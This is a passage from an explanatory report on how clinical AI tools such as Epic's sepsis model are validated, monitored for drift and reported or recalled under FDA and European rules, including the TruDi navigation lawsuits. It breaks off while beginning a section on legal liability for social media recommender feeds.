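Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, and the model's predictions before treatment were no better than chance, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information. Some decline is expected in any model because less information is available early in a hospital stay, but a fall to chance is a large one. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had begun testing or treatment before the criteria were met. Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles,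 study finds*. Such benefits are possible, since Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether patients recovered.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*), and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

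*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and found the new one clearly better. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. Staff would still have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

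Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers score a model by patient or by prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, the usual method, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The AUROC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they scored each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUROC to 0.53. The researchers suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful. The study is a preprint from one health system, but it gives hospitals a good reason to test alerts as staff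 receive them.

### What a hospital can watch

A validation tests a model at one time and place, and monitoring repeats the test. A hospital can start by monitoring the inputs, because this doesn't require knowing what happened to the patients. It can compare each input's average, range and share of missing values with those in the training data. This would reveal a change in a laboratory's units. It could also reveal slower laboratory work, which matters for Epic's new model because its scores in the first hour are unreliable without a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that hour, before a count was available.

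These checks look for drift, a change over time that can make a model's predictions worse. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the MHRA, Britain's medical devices regulator, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the model's inputs, as when the local population ages. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, as when a new variant of Covid-19 causes different symptoms. Input checks can miss concept drift entirely because every value may look normal.

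Hospitals also monitor the model's outputs, such as the share of patients above the alert threshold. If that share rises from 5% to 9% in a week, either the patients are sicker or something has broken. Each hospital has to learn what is normal from its own data. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

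Once outcomes are known, the hospital can check calibration. If a model gives 500 patients a 20% risk, about 100 of them should develop the disease. If only 60 do, the model now overestimates the risk. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) rescaled the score for a test on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system, and found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. That gap is large given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. A hospital could use such a score to rank patients, but should not tell a family that it is the probability of sepsis.

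The hospital should then repeat the comparison for separate groups of patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model would have triggered a false alert for 12% of all patients without sepsis, but for under 1% of those younger than 34 and 32% of those older than 69. It caught 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest group and 67% in the oldest. A threshold chosen from the overall figures would suit neither group well. Some groups are too small for firm conclusions. Dutta and colleagues' estimates for patients recorded as multiracial or of another race are very uncertain because that group had only 36 cases of sepsis.

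Clinicians' responses are the last source of information. Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, argue that physicians can notice errors that automated checks miss, and that hospitals should make reporting them part of routine work. Override counts are hard to interpret without the reasons. If nurses dismiss more alerts than last month, the model may have got worse or the nurses may be tired of the alerts. A falling override rate could mean better alerts or more automation bias. Asking for a short reason with each override and having a second clinician review a sample would help hospitals distinguish between these explanations.

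### How a CUSUM chart detects a gradual decline

Suppose a hospital network uses software to find fractures on X-rays. Each week, the network checks 100 confirmed fractures and counts how many the software missed, usually 5. An alarm triggered by an unusually high weekly count would catch a sudden failure but could overlook a slow decline, in which no single week's count is unusual.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the excess from week to week:

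S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here x(t) is the number of misses in week t, and k is an allowance the hospital subtracts each week. A common choice for k is halfway between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting, so a hospital would use 7 to detect a rise from 5 to 9. The maximum keeps the total from falling below zero, so that a run of good weeks can't hide a later decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the total passes h, here 8.

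| Week | Misses per 100 fractures | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 7 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 + 10 − 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 + 11 − 7 | 9 |

The alarm sounds in week four. A simple chart with its limit three standard deviations above the normal rate would not have triggered an alarm by then, because that limit is about 11.5 misses.

A lower h detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. With these settings, and if misses are independent of one another, the chart would take about five weeks to detect a true rise to 9 per 100 and would give a false alarm roughly once in 35 years. A network running 100 such charts, for different products, sites and patient groups, would get a false alarm about every four months. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, since the chart doesn't show the cause.

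*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that control charts like this one come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform and easier to control than in medicine. If a hospital changed its definition of a disease, it could set off an alarm even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

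### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In the fracture example, the hospital is assumed to learn soon whether the software was right. A breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn which cancers its software missed, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. One remedy is to check an earlier outcome as well. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well it predicts five-day survival. This gives a warning 25 days sooner but would miss a fault that affected only deaths after the fifth day.

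Medical records omit some outcomes. Wong and colleagues used a Sepsis-3 definition that counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis was therefore counted as not having it. If the model had also failed to flag that patient, the analysis would have counted the missing alert as correct. Studies of this type can overstate a model's sensitivity because they leave out untreated patients, who most needed an alert.

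Other software can warn of possible errors without data on patient outcomes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five separately built models read the same scan, and the radiologist sees what share agree with the main product. The hospital does not need access to the product's code or training data, which manufacturers seldom share. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings of disagreement improved accuracy when the main product reported a bleed, whether bleeds were common or rare. But when it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

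A rise in disagreement over several weeks could also reveal drift. But the monitor is weakest where all the models make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues found that its errors were mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeding.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating. Nurses act on its alerts and prevent half of the cases, so 150 patients deteriorate instead of 300. In a calibration check, the model would appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If engineers responded by halving the scores, these patients might fall below the alert threshold and lose the extra care, and the number who deteriorate would return to 300. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the underlying problem, which is that the model learned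 from patients treated without its help.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain stroke patients will not walk again, and the hospital gives them less physiotherapy. With less treatment, fewer of them recover, so the records appear to confirm the predictions and the model would pass every accuracy check.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look accurate without harming anyone. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found it reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new model, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The comparison suggests that the new alerts added little distortion, but it cannot show how much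 was already there.

All the proposed remedies are attempts to estimate what would have happened without the alert. The simplest is an untreated comparison period, in which the software calculates scores that nobody sees. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both tested the new Epic model in this silent mode. Before a launch, this raises little ethical concern, because patients only wait longer for a benefit that nobody has yet established. After a launch, it means taking away a tool that staff may depend on. Wong and colleagues considered silent testing of both models ideal but not feasible, since the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The results of a silent period also go out of date. Dutta and colleagues checked performance every week and detected no drift, but they had less than six months of data.

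A hospital could instead keep the alerts on and withhold a few at random. Suppose it has 10,000 alerts a year, each for a different patient, and withholds 500 of them (5%). If 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, the lowest figure in Wong and colleagues' study, about 65 patients with sepsis would go without an alert. After a year, the hospital could estimate the sepsis rate among the 500 patients to within about 3 percentage points. Doctors would still treat any sepsis they noticed themselves, so the comparison would measure the effect of the alert, not of treatment.

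Randomly withholding alerts is the most convincing method, because chance alone decides who gets one. It is also the hardest to justify to a patient whose warning was withheld. It seems defensible while clinicians are unsure whether the alerts help, provided an ethics committee approves and there is a rule for stopping early. Those conditions get harder to meet as evidence of benefit accumulates. The hospital could reduce the risk by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about its sickest patients. Sixty-five cases are also far too few to detect a small effect on deaths.

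Causal models don't require hospitals to withhold alerts or treatment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose using causal inference to correct for the effects of treatments that doctors give in response to predictions. One common technique gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Suppose doctors immediately treated 80 of 100 flagged patients with similar test results and vital signs, and 8 of the other 20 deteriorated. Each untreated patient would count as five, so the estimate would be that 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated without treatment.

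That estimate is right only if the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices. If the doctors left those 20 patients untreated because the patients looked well, and nobody wrote that down, the true figure would be higher than 40. The method also fails when doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score. It doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, but a wrong assumption could keep a harmful model in use. Hospitals could check such estimates by randomly withholding alerts from a few patients, fewer than if they relied on withholding alone.

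### Monitoring tools based on language models

Two different summaries of the same chart can both be good, whereas a sepsis prediction is eventually right or wrong by some definition of sepsis. Reviewers of summaries therefore need a list of faults to look for, such as a statement the chart does not support, a missing allergy or a wrong dose. They should also read some of the same summaries independently, because frequent disagreement would mean the list is too vague.

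The most direct method is for clinicians to review a random sample. Suppose doctors produce 10,000 notes a month with an AI assistant and 1% contain a serious error. A review of 300 notes would find three errors on average, with about a 5% chance of finding none. If reviewers found three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A sample of this size is therefore enough to notice a very large rise in the error rate but not a doubling. Reviewers can also miss errors, as the dermatology physicians did when they thought citations supported some of CORA's wrong answers.

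Automated graders, which are usually language models themselves, can read every note. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound notes. It would flag 575 of the 10,000 notes, of which 80 would contain serious errors, so clinicians would have to read the flagged notes to find them. A hospital that only wanted the error rate could correct for the grader's mistakes:

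true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

The estimated error rate here is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the grader's own error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 4% of sound notes instead of 5%, the same 575 flags would imply an error rate of 2.3%. The hospital would have to check the grader against clinicians' judgements, and repeat the check whenever a supplier updated either model.

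The 20 errors that the grader missed would be spread among 9,425 unflagged notes, and a random sample of 300 of those notes would probably contain none of them. The missed errors are also unlikely to be random because, as Kim and colleagues found, models tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A grader from a different company may reduce this problem but does not remove it.

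Doctors already correct draft notes before signing them, so a hospital could also track how often they delete a diagnosis or change a dose. As with overrides, fewer edits could mean better drafts or less careful reading. A hospital can also keep a fixed set of old cases, with an agreed list of errors the assistant should avoid, and run them through the assistant after each update. This would show a sudden change in the model, but not a change in the patients.

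### How many hospitals do this

Most of this monitoring seems not to happen. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. In radiology, Fang and colleagues report that most AI systems in use lack robust monitoring, and that existing monitoring relies largely on staff reviewing small samples of past cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims more broadly that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded. These are researchers' assessments rather than counts of hospitals, but they agree with one another.

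By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's new sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues. The published evidence against the original was by then four years old, and a better version had been available for about three. The original's performance varied between hospitals, so some of the organisations still using it may have tested it locally and been satisfied.

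Small hospitals are short of cases as well as money. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in about 24 weeks, or roughly two a week each. At that rate, one hospital would need almost a year to collect the 100 cases that the hypothetical fracture chart uses every week. Large academic centres did most of the validation described here, so a rural hospital cannot assume the results apply to its patients.

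Manufacturers, by contrast, can have customers at hundreds of sites but often cannot see what happened to the patients. Neither hospitals nor manufacturers can monitor these systems alone, and the MHRA's guidance reflects this by making the manufacturer legally responsible for post-market surveillance and requiring the hospital to help. But the review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* concludes that hospitals still need more specific guidance on how to carry out monitoring.

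Hospitals can combine cases by each running the same analysis and sharing only the totals, an approach known as federated evaluation. Wong and colleagues used it, and FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists a research project on it. The think tank Paragon Health Institute proposes retesting each device periodically, with longer gaps for those that prove stable. The retesting would not reveal the manufacturer's code to hospitals or patients' records to the manufacturer.

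Fang and colleagues want regulators to consider making monitoring tools a condition of sale, with an independent body to oversee them, such as the American College of Radiology for imaging software. Hospitals would then not have to build their own monitoring systems, but each would still need someone with the time to investigate an alarm and the authority to switch the software off.

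## How failures of medical AI are reported and recalled

A hospital that finds a fault in its medical AI can switch the software off to protect its own patients, but it has to tell the manufacturer or the regulator to protect patients elsewhere. The American reporting system grew out of rules for hardware such as stents and hip implants. It can handle devices that visibly break, but wrong predictions are seldom reported.

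### From the bedside to a recall

Suppose a surgeon notices that a navigation screen shows an instrument a centimetre from its true position, and tells the hospital's safety staff. If a patient has died, the hospital must inform both the FDA and the manufacturer. If a patient has a serious injury, it must inform the manufacturer. If nobody was hurt, the hospital may report the malfunction but doesn't have to.

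*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider duties of manufacturers. They must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or 5 if they must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database.

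Each report has fields for the date, the place, the reporter's occupation, a written description and the event type (malfunction, injury or death). Reports also carry more detailed problem codes, which *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts into 27 main categories. One category covers software, including AI, so a frozen screen and a wrong prediction can both fall under it. Reports have no dedicated field for the score a model gave the patient or the alert threshold in use.

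If the manufacturer decides that other customers face the same risk, it starts a recall, and the FDA then classifies the recall by how dangerous the fault is. Many recalled devices stay in the hospital. The usual remedy for software is an update, with instructions to avoid the faulty function until the update arrives.

### Why a wrong prediction seldom becomes a report

A radiologist who trusts a "normal" result from the software has no reason to look for a cancer it missed, whereas a surgeon can see that an instrument is in the wrong place. When the cancer appears a year later, the harm looks like the ordinary course of the disease. To trace the harm to the software, someone would have to retrieve the old scan, check the software's result and suspect that it had changed the radiologist's decision.

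A missed case is more likely to be discovered if the patient soon returns. Babic and colleagues discuss a patient who, in January 2019, got a negative result from software that analyses heart scans, then had serious chest pain and another scan. If the patient had gone to a different hospital, the case might never have entered the database.

Even a miss that somebody notices may not count as a malfunction. Suppose a manufacturer sells fracture software with a stated sensitivity of 95%. The software should miss 50 of every 1,000 fractures, so one missed fracture isn't evidence that it is performing below its specification. If drift raises the number to 100, each extra miss looks the same as an expected one. Detecting the change requires measuring the miss rate, which a system that collects reports one at a time can't do.

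### What the FDA's database contains

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both death reports concerned a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, and each either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most were about DarioHealth's monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes. Their manufacturers may be unusually careful about reporting, or customers may use these products much more often than others, so the counts don't show that the two are the most dangerous. The scarcity of reports about hundreds of other devices is just as hard to interpret.

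The reports also lack basic facts, and those on AI devices lack more of them:

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing location matters most for AI, because a model may work well at one hospital and badly at another. An analyst who found 20 reports of missed fractures could not tell whether they came from 20 hospitals or from one hospital with an unusual scanner.

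A more recent Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 concerning devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have nothing to do with AI, since a scanner with an AI feature can also have ordinary faults, such as a loose cable. Another analysis, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, found that 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but this figure doesn't show how often the devices harm patients.

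Even a report that clearly concerns a wrong prediction may be mistaken. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the other reports to how the data were displayed. Medtronic may well be right, but it was judging its own product and declined to explain every incident fully.

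Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. In a letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Tuoi Tre News. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Such early recalls suggest that many faults were present at launch and that more testing might have found them. Slow drift, which monitoring would have to detect, is a less likely cause. A 2026 study cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled. Neither study includes faults that nobody has noticed.

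### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi helps surgeons operate inside the nose and sinuses, close to the base of the skull and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. It combines scans with instrument tracking to show surgeons where their instruments are, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold TruDi for about three years when it announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

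Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the agency had since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and that at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from another patient's nose. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

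Those two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, had used a balloon to widen a sinus opening in each of them, Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough's alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market with a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, even though Dean had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims. Dean had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

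Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Ralph first tried to find out, without suing, whether the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation or TruDi was at fault. Her lawyer told a court that Dean's records suggested he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, and that the monitoring company had said its equipment seemed to be working. The trial judge ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents. On June 7, 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing, an appeal court overturned the order (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, opinion by Walker, 2024).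 It held that she had not shown why the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden.

On September 21, 2026, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals rejected a petition from Acclarent about disclosing the redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The case is probably Ralph's, since that court hears appeals from Dallas County, where she sued. The court ruled on access to evidence, not on whether Acclarent was at fault or whether the AI had injured anyone.

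### Why the TruDi reports don't establish cause

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than 3 a year before AI was added to about 25 a year afterwards. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but at least four other explanations could account for some or all of it.

The simplest explanation for the increase in reports is that surgeons may have used TruDi more. The FDA's database doesn't record how many operations went well. If the number of operations had grown from 1,000 a year to 9,000, the same risk per operation would have produced about nine times as many reports.

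Faulty instruments could also have caused position errors. In November 2021, soon after the AI announcement, Acclarent recalled 1,543 incorrectly calibrated suction instruments. RegDataLab (2021), which republishes FDA recall data, lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. Any reports about these instruments after the launch would count towards the rise, even if the AI had worked perfectly.

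Ordinary software could also be at fault. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall of 141 units that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had updated the software. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. Tracking an instrument is separate from recognising anatomy, so the software could get the tip's position wrong even if the machine-learning model made no error. The model could also mislead a surgeon by mislabelling the tissue around the tip, even when the tip is shown in the right place.

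Publicity can also prompt reports. A surgeon who has read about a recall may report a discrepancy that would previously have seemed too minor. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one event.

None of this rules out the AI as a cause of the injuries. The two recalls concerned suction instruments and curettes, so they don't by themselves explain strokes after balloon operations. The lack of evidence is also a weak defence for Integra, because the reports were never detailed enough to prove its product safe or unsafe. To trace one injury, investigators would need the software version, a recording of what the screen showed, a scan of the damage and a record of which AI functions were on. To find out whether the AI raised the risk overall, they would need the injury rate per operation with and without it. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, the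 information the software gave and what the staff did with that information. Otherwise, an update might make a fault impossible to reconstruct.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before it releases a significant change. Acclarent submitted version 3 of TruDi on June 23, 2023, and the FDA (2023) replied 28 days later. A month's wait is awkward when engineers want to retrain a model every time hospitals buy new scanners, though it is tolerable for a yearly release.

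Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without a new application. The manufacturer describes in its original application which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper, which led to final guidance in 2024.

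A plan for the fracture software might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version if it missed no more than 50 of 1,000 fractures in a fixed test set. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application, however well it performed.

Such plans let a manufacturer repair drift quickly, which protects patients. But the new version only has to pass tests chosen in advance. If the test set contained few children, an update could make the device worse at reading children's X-rays and still pass. Frequent updates also make incident reports harder to use, because a complaint about a missed fracture is of little help unless engineers know which version read the X-ray. This is already a practical problem in radiology. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices had received software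 updates.

### The argument over monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect drift. The American Hospital Association wanted the agency to collect more information about AI-specific problems, such as unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data. According to 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment staff, the association also wanted stricter monitoring for riskier devices. It warned that small and rural hospitals might lack the people to do this work.

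Manufacturers opposed a separate system for AI. RAPS reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association replied that quality rules already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already study device logs. A second system could make companies document the same work twice without improving safety.

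The weakness in this argument is that complaint handling starts only when someone complains. A log can show that the software classified 10,000 scans as normal, but not which of those patients turned out to have cancer. Existing rules could be enough if manufacturers had to obtain a sample of outcomes from hospitals and check the software's predictions against them. Without such data, a manufacturer could follow every procedure and still miss a decline in accuracy.

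The consultation imposed no new duties. The updated quality regulation that the trade groups had cited took effect in 2026, but the FDA had planned that change before it asked for comments. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the most common problems that inspectors have recorded under the regulation. This suggests that a rule about complaints doesn't ensure that manufacturers handle them well. The inspections cover all kinds of devices, so they don't show that AI manufacturers are worse than others.

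The FDA would also need enough experts to use better data. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one important unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers had since nearly doubled. A government spokesman said the agency applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and was still recruiting. Staffing matters because the FDA does not require most AI devices to be tested on patients before they reach the market, which leaves more faults to find later.

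### Surveillance in Britain and the EU

European deadlines are shorter. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died or become seriously ill unexpectedly, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. Great Britain introduced the same deadlines in June 2025. The EU definition of a serious incident includes harm that a device causes indirectly, so it can cover cases where a wrong answer from software leads a doctor to withhold treatment.

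Trend reporting is probably more useful for AI than the shorter deadlines. Both the EU and Britain require manufacturers to look for statistically significant increases in less serious incidents or expected side effects, and to report those that could change the balance of benefits and risks. This could catch a rise from 50 to 100 missed fractures per 1,000, even if no single miss stood out. But it depends on someone telling the manufacturer about the misses, and a European hospital that never compares its software's results with later diagnoses will have no trend to report.

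### Software outside the reporting system

These duties apply only to medical devices, and much of the software that affects patients is not legally a device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a device, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations. The reasoning is that a doctor who can check the advice will catch the errors. The experiments on automation bias make that assumption doubtful, especially when the doctor is busy.

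The Act also excludes administrative software, including programs that predict costs from old insurance claims. This exclusion would probably cover the algorithm that ranked patients by their expected cost and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Outside researchers found that fault, and no manufacturer had to report it.

The American Hospital Association wants any new monitoring standards to exclude exempt software, arguing that including it could divert staff from riskier devices. That is reasonable for a program that schedules appointments, but harder to defend for software that influences who gets care. In a lawsuit in Minnesota, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for rehabilitation and nursing that patients still needed. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in March 2026 a federal court ordered the insurer to hand over some documents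 about the tool, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Errors by consumer chatbots are even less likely to reach the reporting system. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain, reads that it is probably indigestion and has a heart attack that night. His doctors have no reason to suspect the chatbot unless he or his family mentions the conversation. If they learn of it, they can complain to the company, but if the chatbot is not a medical device, the device rules don't require the company to investigate the complaint or pass it on.

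DarioHealth's glucose monitor is also a consumer product, used at home through an app, yet it is one of the two largest sources of reports in the study by Babic and colleagues. Users contacted the company about problems, and because the product was a medical device, the company had to consider whether each problem was reportable. Many of these reports were of little use, since some users refused to help with troubleshooting or never replied. A chatbot company would often have better evidence, because the conversation records the user's question and the advice given. With the user's consent, the company could send a regulator the conversation and the model's version, which would supply two of the facts missing from the reports on TruDi.

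## Who is held responsible for harm from recommender systems

In the United States, people who believe a social media feed harmed them can sue the company, but must prove that its conduct contributed to their injury. In the EU, regulators can fine a platform for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if nobody can prove an individual injury. By early November 2026, the American lawsuits had produced one jury award to a user and several large settlements, while the European Commission's findings on TikTok's feed were still preliminary.

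### Whether a feed is the platform's own conduct

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of its users' posts. If someone posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the person who made it but generally not the site that hosts it. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or is the platform's own conduct.

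In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a mother's lawsuit against TikTok continue. Her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, had died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You feed had recommended a video of the challenge to her. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's selection and ordering of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 doesn't protect the feed if it is TikTok's own speech, because the law covers only other people's speech. The court might have decided differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

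The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff's father was one of nine people murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, and she alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer by recommending racist posts. The court considered ranking posts a normal part of publishing, like choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, so Section 230 barred her claims. It also found that she had not adequately linked the killer's use of Facebook to his crime. That problem would probably have defeated her case even in the Third Circuit, but the two courts' reasoning on Section 230 is hard to reconcile.

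Many plaintiffs try to avoid this dispute by suing over features that work the same way whatever the posts say, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. One federal court in California manages more than 3,000 of these lawsuits. It dismissed some claims against Meta because they concerned its role as a publisher, and allowed others to proceed. Meta and TikTok appealed, but on August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals, ruling that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The companies must therefore wait for a final judgment before appealing on this ground.

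The Ninth Circuit did not decide which design claims Section 230 bars. Its ruling still hurts the companies, because they may have to hand over internal documents and face a jury before an appeal court considers one of their main defences.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A California state court manages another group of more than 3,000 cases, one of which was the first to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said she became addicted and that this contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about appearance), according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. She accused Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, of negligence and failing to warn users about the risks. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

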